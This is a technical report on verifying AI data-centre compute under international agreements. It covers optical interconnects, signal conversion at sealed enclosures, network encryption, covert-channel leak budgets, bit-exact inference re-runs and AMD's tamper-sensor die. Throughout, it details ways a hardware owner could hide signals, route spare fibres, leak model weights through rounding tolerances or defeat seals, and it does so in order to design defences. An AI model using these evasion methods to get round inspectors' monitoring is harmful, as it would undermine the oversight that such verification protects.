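Copper cables can carry such fast signals for only a few metres. Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* explains that older data centres kept the first network switch in the same rack as the servers, within reach of copper. AI clusters move it to the end of the row, so the links from servers to switches and between switches have to be optical.

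To reach the removable module, called a pluggable transceiver, the electrical signal has to cross the switch's circuit board and a connector. It can lose up to 22 decibels on the way, leaving less than 1% of its power. *Silicon Photonics for AI Clusters*, from the GPU rental company Lambda, describes the module as containing a laser and a signal processor that corrects the signal's distortion.

Co-packaged optics puts the optical parts beside the switch chip, in the same package, and the fibre plugs straight into them. The signal loses only about 4 decibels, so about 40% of its power arrives and the extra signal processor is unnecessary. These are the main products:

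| Switch | Network type | Total bandwidth (terabits per second) | Optical ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Quantum-X Q3450 | InfiniBand | 115.2 | 144 at 800 gigabits per second |
| Nvidia Spectrum-X SN6810 | Ethernet | 102.4 | 128 at 800 |
| Nvidia Spectrum-X SN6800 | Ethernet | 409.6 | 512 at 800 |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 6 Davisson | Ethernet | 102.4 | 512 at 200 |

Broadcom (2025) announced Davisson in October. According to Converge Digest, it uses over 70% less power for optics than pluggable modules would. The power saving Nvidia claims has grown over time. Its earlier post gave 30 watts per connection for pluggable optics and 9 watts for co-packaged optics, while its current product page gives 25 watts and 5 watts per port. A separate Nvidia post on its Ethernet switches shows that "port" here means 1.6 terabits per second, or two of the ports in the table. Lambda's *Unbox one of NVIDIA's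 first co-packaged optics switches with us* compares whole switches and puts the Q3450 at 3.95 kilowatts, against 7.0 kilowatts for a standard model.

These switches are now in commercial use. In July 2026, Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production* reported that Nvidia had begun shipping its Ethernet model to selected partners, while Broadcom was shipping limited numbers of an older model. *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* (Rojas, 2026) describes a cluster in Quebec that Lambda and Nvidia call the first large deployment. In Lambda's tests, co-packaged optics cut network delay by 3.8% within a rack and by 10.1% across a pod, and ran at a median of 36 °C, compared with 51 °C for pluggable modules.

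### Nowhere to insert an interlock

Pluggable transceivers make it easy for a third party to add an interlock. The data is still electrical when it reaches the transceiver's standard socket, so the interlock could go there without changes to the accelerator or the switch chip. But the owner can swap modules just as easily, and each one contains a processor and a laser that an inspector can't see from outside. Lambda estimates that a data centre with 128,000 GPUs needs about 655,000 transceivers, or about five per GPU.

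Co-packaged optics removes most of these parts, so the owner has fewer places to hide something. Only the lasers stay outside the sealed package, because they sometimes need replacing. The Q3450 has 18 removable laser modules, each feeding eight ports, and inspectors would still have to check those. But co-packaging also removes the socket, so either the manufacturer's own chip has to encrypt the data before it becomes light, or the checker has to convert the light back to an electrical signal at the boundary.

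So far this mainly affects switches. In Nvidia's demonstration of a Quantum-X switch, the GPU racks at the other end of the fibres still use pluggable modules, so a guarantee processor on a rack's network card can work as before. The difficulty arises if the boundary also encloses switches, as it would around a pod, or if manufacturers later build optics into the accelerator's package.

### Turning light into bits and back

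MIRI suggests a strict rule for the boundary, under which no light that the owner's hardware has produced may leave the enclosure. The checker ends each fibre at the wall and sends the data on with a laser of its own. Engineers call this optical-electrical-optical conversion. It has six steps:

1. The owner's fibre ends at a receiver that the checker controls, behind a filter that admits only the agreed wavelength.
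2. A light detector turns the brightness of the light into an electric current. An ordinary detector responds only to brightness, so the current carries no record of polarisation (the direction in which the light wave vibrates).
3. At each tick of its clock, the receiver matches the current to the nearest of a few permitted levels, usually four on links this fast, and writes down the bits for that level.
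4. Error-correction circuits repair any bits that the receiver misread.
5. The checker's hardware logs, encrypts or blocks the data.
6. A new laser sends the remaining bits into a second fibre, at its own wavelength and in time with the checker's clock.

An owner might try to hide a signal in an extra wavelength, in the light's polarisation or in tiny shifts in pulse timing. None of these survives, because the outgoing light depends only on the bits and the checker's equipment, just as retyping a letter preserves the words but not the handwriting or any invisible ink.

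However, conversion preserves the longer gaps between packets, and an owner can vary those too. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore store packets briefly and release them on a fixed schedule. In their example, the device collects data from a 100-gigabit link for 10 milliseconds at a time, enough for up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes. The number of packets in each batch could still carry about 19 bits of hidden information, which adds up to about 1,900 bits a second. MIRI considers a few thousand bits a second tolerable, since smuggling out a model of 70 billion parameters at 5,000 bits a second would take more than three years.

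A delay of 10 milliseconds hardly matters to someone waiting for a chatbot's answer, but it would badly slow a training run in which accelerators exchange data many times in each step. If the device held packets for only 10 microseconds, each batch would contain up to 625 packets and could carry about 9 hidden bits. At 100,000 batches a second, the hidden channel would grow to nearly a million bits a second.

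Cankaya and colleagues suggest fixing the number and order of packets that each connection sends per batch, which removes most of this channel. Training traffic comes in bursts, though, so a fixed rate would either delay the bursts or fill the quiet periods with dummy packets. Conversion also passes on anything the owner has hidden in the data itself.

### The price of conversion

The cost depends mostly on how much traffic has to leave the enclosure. MIRI expects a pod of eight NVL72 racks, or 576 GPUs, to need less than 10 gigabits a second of outside traffic if it only answers users' requests and handles every stage of the work itself. That seems right. Cankaya and colleagues use figures of 2,000 tokens a second per GPU and about 200 bytes per token, which would put the pod's answers at 1.8 gigabits a second. A handful of 200- or 400-gigabit transceivers would be plenty, and the faster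 links between racks could stay unchanged inside the enclosure.

Pre-training, the long first stage of training a large model, is the most expensive case because pods have to exchange updates constantly. MIRI estimates that each pod would need hundreds of fast transceivers, costing a single-digit percentage of the cost of the servers. If an eight-rack pod needs one 800-gigabit connection to the outside for each of its 576 GPUs, it needs 1,152 transceivers, because each conversion uses one facing in and one facing out. At $500 each, they would cost $576,000, or 1.8% of the $32 million that MIRI's assumptions imply for the eight racks. At $1,500 each, the share would be 5.4%. The hardware that logs and encrypts the data would be an additional cost.

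Conversion also uses some of the power that co-packaged optics saves. Lambda's plans connect 576 GPUs with 12 switches, which have 1,728 ports in total. That is exactly enough for two layers of switches, with 576 links between the GPUs and the first layer and another 576 between the first layer and the second. If the enclosure surrounds the racks and the first layer, the 576 links to the second layer cross its boundary.

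By Nvidia's figures, co-packaged optics saves 20 watts per 1.6 terabits, or 17.3 kilowatts over all 12 switches. Lambda compared whole switches and found a saving of 36.6 kilowatts, perhaps because its figure includes savings outside the optics. Converting 1.6 terabits takes two sets of optics, which together use 50 watts if they are pluggable and 10 watts if the checker's device has its own co-packaged optics.

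| Optics in the checker's device | Power for 576 conversions (kilowatts) | Share of the saving lost, by Nvidia's figures | Share of the saving lost, by Lambda's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluggable | 14.4 | 83% | 39% |
| Co-packaged | 2.9 | 17% | 8% |

The comparison is approximate because Nvidia's figures are for its Ethernet switches and Lambda's are for InfiniBand. Lambda lists a Blackwell Ultra GPU at 1,400 watts, so even the worst case, 14.4 kilowatts, would run only about ten of the pod's 576 GPUs. A pod designed for training could therefore use pluggable optics and lose most of the optical savings without much effect on its total electricity use.

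Reliability may suffer more, because Nvidia's claim of 15 times higher reliability rests largely on eliminating pluggable transceivers. Co-packaged switches removed the need for 1,728 of them, and the 1,152 added here are two-thirds of that number. The added signal processors would also cancel some of the reduction in delay. Wherever a pluggable module remains, a checker can avoid a separate conversion by fitting an interlock where the data is still electrical.

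### Watching the light without stopping it

A passive tap is cheaper than conversion and needs no power. It is a piece of glass that diverts a fixed share of the light to the checker's receiver. If the share is 10%, the main signal loses only about half a decibel. The tap works equally well with pluggable and co-packaged optics because it needs access only to the fibre. Cankaya and colleagues pair such taps with isolators, which let light through in one direction only, so the observer can read a link but cannot send anything back along it.

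A tap can't block anything, so hidden signals in the light still reach their destination. It may detect them, but only if its receiver is sensitive to the wavelengths and other properties of the light that carry them. If the owner encrypts the link, the tap records data that the checker can't read. Cankaya and colleagues propose that the checker keep a fingerprint of the encrypted data and that the owner keep the keys. If challenged later, the owner would have to show what the data was.

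MIRI suggests saving money by having one sensor watch many links, with shutters or an optical switch switching it among them at random. Suppose one sensor serves all 576 links of a pod and switches to a random link every second. If the owner ran a hidden signal on one link for an hour, the sensor would check that link at least once with 99.8% probability. For a one-minute signal, the probability is about 10%. An 800-gigabit-per-second link can carry a terabyte, enough for a very large model, in ten seconds, so ordinary but undeclared traffic could easily escape detection. Random sampling therefore helps mainly against slow channels that the owner has to keep running for a long time. MIRI would also keep the sensor's capabilities secret, so that the owner has to guess what it would miss.

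### Encryption in the network standards

Encryption limits who can use the data, even if someone diverts the light. It helps a checker only if the guarantee processor controls the keys. Standards differ in which hardware needs the keys.

MACsec, the established encryption standard for Ethernet, encrypts data between two neighbouring devices. Each switch along the route decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the next stretch, so the checker has to trust every switch. Manufacturers can put MACsec in a separate chip just before a pluggable module. Co-packaged optics leave no room for a separate chip, so the switch chip has to do the encryption.

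UALink is an open standard for scale-up links. Supporters including AMD, Cisco and Hewlett Packard Enterprise offer it as an alternative to NVLink. The UALink Consortium's *UALink 1.0 White Paper* (2025) lists end-to-end encryption and authentication among the standard's features. UALink covers machines of one to four racks with cables under four metres, so links may cross a rack's enclosure on copper instead of fibre.

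According to Synopsys' *Securing UALink*, UALink's designers at first left security to other layers of software, then added a security component called UALinkSec in later drafts. Synopsys now sells a circuit design for UALinkSec, which SemiWiki describes as using AES-GCM at the full speed of the link, with optional authentication. A checker would have to require authentication, because without it an attacker could alter the data unnoticed.

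UALink 2.0 followed in April 2026. *UALink 2.0 Targets NVIDIA's Grip on AI Interconnects* notes that hardware for the first version had not yet reached the market. Converge Digest's *UALink 2.0 Adds In-Network Compute, Chiplet Support and 200G Performance* reports that the new version lets the network perform calculations. UALink switches that do this would have to decrypt the data, as NVLink's would, so the encryption would no longer be end-to-end.

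Ultra Ethernet, an open standard designed mainly for scale-out networks, has an optional security layer that encrypts data between the two endpoints, so the switches in between need no keys. The standard is much longer than UALink's. Its first release candidate has 565 pages, according to SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks*, which would be a considerable burden for a checker auditing the hardware. For scale-up links that borrow Ultra Ethernet's lower layers, slides by Broadcom (2026) appear to leave encryption to each accelerator's designer. A board-level guarantee processor that has to work with any accelerator could not assume that these links were encrypted.

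| Method | What the checker can record | Can it block traffic? | Does it remove hidden optical signals? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive tap on every link | All the data, though unreadable if encrypted | No | No, though it may detect them | A receiver for each link |
| Randomly switched tap | Samples | No | No, though it may detect them | One receiver for many links |
| Link encryption | Nothing, unless the encrypting hardware also keeps a log | Yes, by withholding keys | No | Support in the manufacturer's chip, or a separate device on the electrical side |
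| Conversion at the boundary | All the data, though unreadable if encrypted | Yes | Yes, except in the timing of packets | Two transceivers for each link |

Once the checker's device has converted the light into bits, it can encrypt them itself, without help from the accelerator's maker or any need to trust the maker's keys. A tap is probably enough where a covert owner expects later audits, but an overt owner would ignore what the tap recorded.

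### The hole in the wall

Fibres also need a way through the enclosure. If each of the 162 network connections of a Vera Rubin rack uses a cable 3 millimetres thick, the bundle needs an opening of about 15 square centimetres. That is smaller than the coolant pipe, but an inspector could easily overlook one more thin cable among so many. MIRI points out that a fibre is less than a millimetre thick and that an owner could hide one inside almost any solid object.

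Inspectors also have to count the fibres inside approved cables, not just the cables. An 800-gigabit connection with four 200-gigabit lanes in each direction uses eight fibres, but a common type of cable contains twelve. The other four are unused but already pass through the enclosure wall, so they could carry an unapproved connection. Inspectors therefore have to either use cables without spare fibres or cut the spares off at the wall.

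MIRI would route cables through conduits with at least two right-angle bends, which leave no straight path for a tool. The bends have to be gentle enough for the fibre, since light leaks out of a tight curve. A mesh in the enclosure wall would also need to continue around the conduit, or someone could drill in at the opening without setting off an alarm.

A tidier solution is for the checker to build the converting device into the wall, so that the owner's fibres end on the inside and the checker's begin on the outside. No fibre then passes through the wall, so there is no opening for a spare one. Technicians can still replace a damaged cable on either side without breaking the seal.

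### Links whose partner can change

An optical circuit switch redirects light from one fibre to another, typically with tiny movable mirrors, without converting it to an electrical signal. Google uses such switches between its racks of TPUs. MIRI mentions them only as a way to move a sensor among many links, but they also make it harder to check which machines are connected. Sealing both ends of a cable normally shows which two machines it connects. If the cable leads to an optical circuit switch, the owner can connect the same fibre to a different machine within moments, without touching a seal.

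A tap or converter at the enclosure wall would not detect a switch rerouting the data, because it handles the data that leaves but not the route taken afterwards. The switch records every change, but the owner controls those records. Encryption would make the data unreadable to an unapproved machine if the guarantee processors at both ends confirm each other's identity and agree on new keys whenever the light is interrupted.

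A rack of 64 TPUs has 96 optical links to other racks, so one reconfiguration could require 96 of these identity checks. The checks can run at the same time, and operators mostly rearrange racks when a job starts or a part fails, so the delay should be small. If the guarantee processor checked its partners only once, at installation, the owner could pass that check and then redirect the fibres to an undeclared cluster.

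## An enclosure around a whole pod, with no trust in the chips

A device that converts all the light at an enclosure wall works the same way regardless of which chips produced the data. In 2026, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative each published proposals that build on this property. The proposals put the boundary around a pod or a whole data centre, record or hash all the wired traffic that crosses it, and treat every accelerator inside as untrusted. No board needs its own guarantee processor, so these proposals are an alternative to the sealed board.

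In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, Cankaya advises researchers to stop prioritising processors that two rival states could both trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics for treaty inspections and, by his account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In his design, each side trusts only its own processors. The two sides jointly inspect only the parts that contain no logic, such as the enclosure and the glass splitters that copy light from a fibre.

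The enclosure therefore only has to stop data from leaving by any route except the monitored links. Unlike a mesh around a board, it doesn't protect a key or have a tamper response.

At a site that answers users' requests, the boundary can be as small as one pod. Training needs either a boundary around all the hardware working on the same model, which may be the whole cluster, or extra taps on the much faster links between pods.

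### Why a small leak is tolerable

An owner who controls the hardware can always get a few bits out, for instance by making the pod slightly warmer or cooler. MIRI therefore aims to keep hidden traffic down to a few thousand bits a second for each rack or pod instead of zero. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte (8 bits) each, would take this long to leave at 5,000 bits a second:

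time = (70 × 10^9 × 8) / 5,000 = 1.12 × 10^8 seconds, or about 3.5 years

By then the model would be obsolete. Pods that train a model together also have to exchange far more data than this, so an owner couldn't secretly join several of them into one training run by the usual methods.

However, the limit applies to each pod, and a site with 100,000 accelerators has about 174 pods of 576 accelerators each. If all the pods held the same model and each leaked a different part, the whole model could leak out in about a week. But the owner would need a working hidden channel in every pod, and inspectors would only need to find one of them.

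The limit is also less useful against small secrets. One token takes about 17 bits, so 5,000 bits a second is roughly 300 tokens a second. The pod can produce over a million tokens a second, so the limit would make a hidden service for many users unworkable, but the answers to a few dangerous questions would still get out easily. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that other checks on how the accelerators spend their time have to cover it.

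Regular memory wipes would make secret training harder. The checker fills all the memory in a pod with random data, then demands randomly chosen pieces of it within a deadline. The owner can meet the deadline only by keeping the random data in memory, which leaves no room for anything else. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for the pod's working memory and hours for its solid-state drives. Between daily wipes, a leak of 5,000 bits a second could save only 54 megabytes, so an owner training a model in secret would lose almost all of each day's progress. An undeclared drive inside a server would defeat the wipe. Experiments with the method are still at an early stage.

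### How much noise the checker needs

The Shannon–Hartley formula gives the most data that any channel can carry in the presence of noise:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here *C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* is the bandwidth in hertz, and *S/N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power at the receiver. A hidden radio with a billion hertz of bandwidth and a signal as strong as the noise could carry a billion bits per second.

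To hold the same radio to 1,000 bits a second, log₂(1 + *S/N*) has to be one millionth. *S/N* is then 2^0.000001 − 1, or about 7 × 10^−7, so the noise must be about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal. In decibels, where every 10 decibels is a factor of ten, *S/N* is about −62.

The checker can reach that ratio by weakening the signal, adding noise, or both. MIRI combines them in one expression:

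S/N ≤ (P × a) / J

*P* is the strongest signal the owner can send unnoticed, *a* is the share of it that gets through the barriers, and *J* is the power of the checker's noise. If the barriers let through one ten-thousandth of the signal, the noise has to be about 144 times as strong as the original signal.

This assumes that the noise reaches the receiver at full strength, which is reasonable for a receiver hidden in the next rack, behind a metal sheet but in range of the noise generator. For a receiver outside the pod's enclosure, the wall weakens both the noise and the signal, so the benefits of the wall and the noise don't simply multiply.

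Some existing enclosures, built to an American intelligence standard, weaken radio waves by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion. That much shielding is difficult and expensive to achieve for a pod, which needs openings for strong airflow, thick power cables and many fibres. MIRI therefore proposes a cheaper shell and compensates for its weaker shielding with noise and sensors.

### The defence, layer by layer

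MIRI's example is a shell around eight NVL72 racks, with several other defences in and around it:

| Layer | Channel it suppresses |
|---|---|
| Sheet-metal shell, with metal sheets between racks | Radio waves and sound in air |
| Conduits with at least two right-angle bends | Radio waves and sound that leak through openings |
| Filters on power cables | Electrical signals in the mains wiring |
| Noise generators | Weak signals that get past the barriers |
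| Listening sensors | Signals strong enough to be heard over the noise |
| Breaks in the coolant lines | Sound and electrical signals in pipes and water |
| Air gaps and vibration mounts | Vibration through racks and floor |
| Guards, cameras and inspections | Smuggled drives, hidden fibres and damage to the other layers |

Almost all the radio leakage from the enclosure will come through seams, doors and openings, because solid metal blocks radio waves so well. At 800 megahertz, they lose about 9 decibels for every 7 micrometres of mild steel, so a solid sheet one millimetre thick would in theory weaken them by more than 1,000 decibels. Inspectors can look for leaks by switching on a noise generator inside the enclosure and measuring outside. Metal also blocks ultrasound well, and each right-angle bend in a conduit weakens ultrasound by another 15 to 25 decibels.

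Power cables are harder to secure because a filter has to let through the mains current, which alternates 50 or 60 times a second, and in practice it also passes signals up to several thousand hertz. If the filter passes 10,000 hertz of bandwidth and the signal is 100 times stronger than the noise, the formula gives about 67,000 bits a second for each cable. The 64 power cables in a pod could together carry 4.3 million bits a second.

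MIRI estimates that injecting noise into each cable could cut this to tens of bits a second. But at 50 bits a second each, 64 cables would leak 3,200 bits a second, nearly two-thirds of a 5,000-bit limit, before counting any other leaks.

The noise would normally also keep the checker's own sensors from detecting signals. One solution is to give the sensors an exact copy of the noise to subtract. Ordinary radio equipment has reduced noise by a factor of about 8,000 this way. Another solution is to switch the noise off briefly, at times the owner can't predict, and listen then. Either way, any signal from the owner that is too faint for the checker's sensors to detect is probably also too faint for the owner's receiver to pick out of the noise.

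Coolant needs its own solution because sound and electricity both travel well along a water-filled pipe. MIRI suggests letting the water fall through air into a transparent tank, to break the column of water, and electrically grounding the pipes and water. If each rack needed three litres a second, as a Vera Rubin rack might, 24 litres would have to fall through the air every second. The pod would also need pumps to restore the pressure and some way to keep the exposed water clean. MIRI doesn't work out these details, and data-centre operators may well object to them.

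Racks that don't touch one another and stand on vibration mounts can't easily pass sound through their frames. MIRI would also put under each rack a plate of tempered glass that would shatter if somebody drilled up through the floor.

All these layers depend on people. The shell has doors, so technicians can replace a failed GPU without cutting a seal, but somebody has to watch what they carry in and out. If 2% of GPUs fail each year, a pod of 576 would need about a dozen replacements annually. MIRI suggests multinational guards, motion sensors and unannounced inspections of randomly chosen hardware. Inspectors would look for parts with no legitimate purpose in a server, such as an ultrasonic transmitter.

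MIRI expects the parts to cost less than 1% as much as the racks, and expects the defence to have the advantage over a covert owner in a guarded facility. But this conclusion comes from a three-week study of published research. MIRI had no prototype when it published the design in May 2026, and it says states would probably want to build one and try to defeat it before relying on it.

### What happens to the recorded traffic

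The checker's device at the edge computes a hash for each group of data packets and sends only the hashes out of the building, while the owner keeps the data. Months later, the checker can pick a hash at random and ask for the data behind it. The owner feeds that data into a small, isolated group of computers on the same site, made up of three sets: one trusted by the owner, one by the checker and one by a third party. Each set confirms that the data matches the hash, re-runs the AI model on the recorded request, compares the result with the recorded answer and checks that the work followed the agreed rules. If all three agree, only a short verdict leaves the room. Missing data counts as a failed check, and a mismatch or disagreement starts an investigation.

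Neither side has to trust the other's hashing chip. A splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the device sends to the checker, so the owner can recompute the hashes and confirm that the device sends nothing else. Each hash also has to cover enough data that the checker can't guess its contents. If a hash covered a single token, the checker could hash every token in the model's vocabulary and read the answers by comparing the hashes.

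Cankaya and colleagues add a filter for messages hidden in each packet's addressing information. Some of that information must be unpredictable for security reasons, so the device overwrites it with random numbers. Both sides contribute to each number and commit to their contributions before revealing them, so neither can choose the result.

### The leak through the model's own answers

The largest leak may be through the monitored link itself. Accelerators round their results in slightly different ways, so a re-run may not exactly match the original. If the checker tolerates small differences, the owner can use them to hide a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would still get through with the best statistical checks.

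That is enough to undermine the limit. A pod of 576 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could hide about 115,000 bits a second in its answers, which is 23 times the 5,000 at which a theft would take years. At that rate, the owner could extract the 70-billion-parameter model in about eight weeks. For a site of 200,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues calculate a leak of 40 million bits a second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in less than three days. These are worst cases, in which every GPU is busy and the owner controls every answer. But until somebody closes this channel, spending more on metal walls and power filters will do little to reduce the total leak.

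Cankaya and colleagues also do not limit hidden data entering the pod. An owner could disguise a forbidden model as users' uploads and run it inside the pod. The hashes would cover those uploads, but an audit of a small random sample might miss them or fail to recognise them as a model.

### What still depends on the accelerator

Recording the traffic depends little on the type of hardware, because a device at the edge of the pod can hash packets from a GPU, a TPU or a wafer in the same way. The enclosure and filters need adjusting only for size, power and cooling. Baker and colleagues consider it very difficult to add taps to the connections of individual chips, but see fewer obstacles for servers, racks and pods, where traffic is slower, specifications are more open and designs are more modular.

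The dependence on the chip's design returns when the checker re-runs the work. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. An accelerator adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends partly on its circuits and partly on its software.

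In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) repeated runs on Nvidia GPUs with the same GPU model, software and other settings, and got results identical to the last bit, even on different physical cards. The exceptions were a few routines in which parallel calculations add to the same number in no fixed order. To make a run repeatable, the owner has to avoid such routines and disclose five things: the type of accelerator, the exact model weights, the software versions, how the work is divided among chips, and how many requests the accelerator processed together at each step. Only the last changes constantly, and recording it takes one extra number per step.

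He also wrote a program that simulates the GPUs' arithmetic on an ordinary CPU. It predicted the exact results of a small language model on four types of Nvidia GPU. This should close most of the channel in the model's answers, because any difference from the prediction would count as a failure.

However, the program needs a detailed profile of each chip. For the A100, it has to reproduce how the chip adds eight products at a time in one of its number formats, and where it cuts off digits. For one mathematical function, Cankaya tried all roughly four billion possible inputs on a real GPU and stored the outputs in a four-gigabyte table. He has profiles for four generations of Nvidia hardware. A checker would have to do similar work for each new design from Google, Huawei or Cerebras, and would need access to a working chip to measure.

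Re-running the job on the same type of accelerator would avoid most of this work. Cankaya suggests that the checker's small trusted computer send the inputs to an untrusted accelerator, keep the owner's claimed result secret so that the accelerator can't copy it, and then compare the two results. Since the checker doesn't need to trust this accelerator, the owner could presumably supply it, which would help with chips that the checker's country can't buy. The accelerator must still repeat its own results exactly, which an analog photonic card can't do, so neither method would close the channel for such a card.

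These experiments also cover only running finished models, not training them. Training uses many more chips, and each step depends on the last, so checking a step requires the full state of the model just before it. The claim of hardware independence is therefore strong for capturing evidence, plausible for re-running models on digital accelerators, and mostly untested for everything else.

### Trusting the chips instead

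If the accelerators could produce reliable records of what they had run, the checker would have much less to re-run. In a conference talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposes extending attestation to an entire data centre. The operator would combine signed statements from the CPUs, GPUs and network chips with verifiable controls on who enters the building and tamper-evident cameras whose footage outsiders could view.

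The operator could then prove, for example, that a particular model was running with particular safeguards, without revealing the model's weights. Nobody would have to store all the traffic or study how each chip rounds its numbers. Aarne also expects commercial benefits, because customers and regulators would have more reason to trust the site. He says much of the technology exists in separate pieces but still needs development and common standards.

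As with Nvidia's protection for a whole rack, the checker has to trust the companies that put the keys in the chips, so the proposal suits regulators better than rival states. It also doesn't cover older accelerators such as the Tesla M40. MIRI's approach avoids both problems but takes much more physical work, including setting up the shell, the power filters and a large store of recorded data. Both approaches need cameras and strict control of the building, so a site equipped for one would already have some of what the other needs.

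### Guards, and an owner who fears getting caught

Someone with a saw can cut through the sheet-metal shell, and the shell can't detect the cut. Cankaya assumes that seals and physically unclonable functions will not be enough on their own against a highly capable state in the near future, so people and cameras have to monitor the site continuously. The owner has to accept this monitoring for as long as the agreement lasts. Most of the cost of guards is per site, so the approach suits a few large data centres better than many small ones.

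The scheme also assumes a covert adversary, who has to get past every layer undetected. The risk of discovery deters less if alarms are ambiguous. A hash that fails to match doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray. False accusations could destroy the agreement if the checker treats every mismatch as a violation, but excusing too many would let the owner pass off cheating as error. Cankaya says both sides must agree in advance how to investigate mismatches, but he doesn't yet specify a procedure.

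The pod completely fails the binding condition against an overt adversary. An owner who expels the guards has 576 working GPUs without opening a seal or moving a board. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that a monitored site is still controllable in the worst case, because cutting its power from a single point stops every chip. That works while the owner cooperates, but a state that has withdrawn from the agreement can turn the power back on.

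The guards must also know where the accelerators are. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitoring known sites remains feasible even if dangerous work comes to need less computing power, but finding hidden sites does not. They cite Epoch AI's search of public sources, which located the buildings housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. Satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. By Nvidia's figures, 10 megawatts could run about 4,000 Rubin GPUs, or seven pods of the size MIRI would enclose.

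## Protection moved inside the chip package

MIRI's shell surrounds eight racks and leaves the chips inside unmodified. Two other designs put the protection inside the chip package. AMD plans to sell chips with a layer of sensors bonded to the back of the compute die. In *Guaranteeable Memory*, a 2025 workshop paper, Petrie proposes a guarantee processor underneath the accelerator's memory. If the owner moved the accelerator to another board, either device would move with it. But only manufacturers can put anything inside a package, so neither design could protect accelerators already in use.

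### The exposed side of a chip

A chip's transistors sit on the front of the silicon, covered by layers of metal wiring. Manufacturers mount most fast chips upside down, with the wiring against the package and the bare back of the silicon facing the cooler. A protective mesh in the wiring layers guards only the front.

The back of the chip needs protection because silicon is transparent to near-infrared light. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains that an attacker can remove the lid, grind the silicon thinner and watch through it as the transistors switch, or fire a laser at them to cause errors. Watching the transistors could reveal a guarantee processor's signing key. A well-aimed laser could make a signature check wrongly pass, as a voltage glitch can.

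AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026), a security bulletin from September, describes an attack of this kind on an older FPGA. Probing the back of the chip with light could expose part of its configuration after decryption. AMD said such access was outside the threat model for these chips. It advised customers at higher risk to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures, or potting (setting the chip in resin). AMD can't add sensors to chips it has already sold, so any barrier has to go around them.

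### AMD's sensor die

Two months later AMD announced three Versal TR chips for uses such as defence, finance and data-centre networking. Each combines ordinary processor cores, circuits for AI arithmetic and the programmable logic of an FPGA. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, which reprints the announcement, a second die covers the entire back of the compute die and detects physical attacks. If somebody tampers with the second die or removes it, the chip will not start.

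AMD's product page describes the sensors only as an array across the full die. A patent application by Xilinx, which AMD owns, gives a possible design, though AMD has not confirmed that Versal TR uses it. Lebuff, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Tamper sensor for 3-dimensional die stacking*, describe a check with four steps:

1. The compute die sends a test signal to the sensor die.
2. The signal passes through chains of small memory cells that cover the sensor die.
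3. A circuit at the edge reads what comes out and returns it through vertical wires in the silicon.
4. The compute die decides from the result whether somebody has tampered with the stack.

Grinding or drilling through the sensor die would break some of the chains. Its metal wiring would presumably block the infrared view as well.

An attacker might replace the sensor die with a dummy that returns the expected signal. AMD's product page mentions "cryptographic binding" between the sensor die and the compute die, which may be meant to prevent this. AMD hasn't explained the term, but TechRadar takes it to mean that each sensor die works only with its own compute die.

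AMD warns that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof and that the protection covers only specified methods of attack. Its public product page doesn't link to the document that lists those methods. Outsiders can't test the claims until AMD has samples, which are expected in the second half of 2027 (Sugue, 2026, *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*). AMD plans production for the first half of 2028.

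### Covering the face that sheds the heat

On a data-centre accelerator, the sensor die would lie between the compute die and the cooler, so nearly all the heat would have to pass through it. Versal TR won't show whether this works, because its chips are much smaller. *AMD Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2 for Vision and Automotive* (Knopp and Chu, 2024) puts the largest standard chip in the family at 184 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, about 9% of an H100's rate.

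The conduction formula for enclosure walls gives a rough answer for a 1,200-watt B200. The thicknesses and conductivities below are typical values, since AMD has not published its own:

| Layer between the compute die and the cooler | Thickness (mm) | Conductivity (watts per metre per °C) | Temperature difference (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin silicon sensor die | 0.1 | 120 | 0.6 |
| Thicker silicon sensor die | 0.5 | 120 | 3 |
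| Direct bond through glass-like oxide | 0.002 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Solder bumps with resin between them | 0.02 | 1 | 15 |

The bond therefore affects the chip's temperature more than the silicon does. A thin sensor die with a direct bond would add less than 2 °C on average, or about 5 °C over a part of the chip that gave off three times the average heat. A good cooler could probably handle that. Solder bumps would raise the temperature much more.

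AMD uses direct bonding to attach an extra memory die on top of the cache in some of its processors, according to the failure-analysis magazine EDFA (2025). It later moved that die underneath the processor so that the hot cores could sit closer to the cooler. A sensor die can't move underneath because it has to cover the back of the chip. Heat doesn't seem to rule out a sensor die there, but nobody appears to have published a test at a kilowatt.

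The accelerator's designers would also have to add the vertical wires and the checking circuit to the compute die, so the method would not work for an accelerator whose maker refused to change its silicon.

Even then, the sensor die would protect only against somebody who opens the package. An owner who wants unrestricted use of the accelerator could move the whole package to another board, where it would start normally. The sensors would be more useful if the compute die held a key and ran only with a signed message from its guarantee processor, because they would then protect the circuits that check the message.

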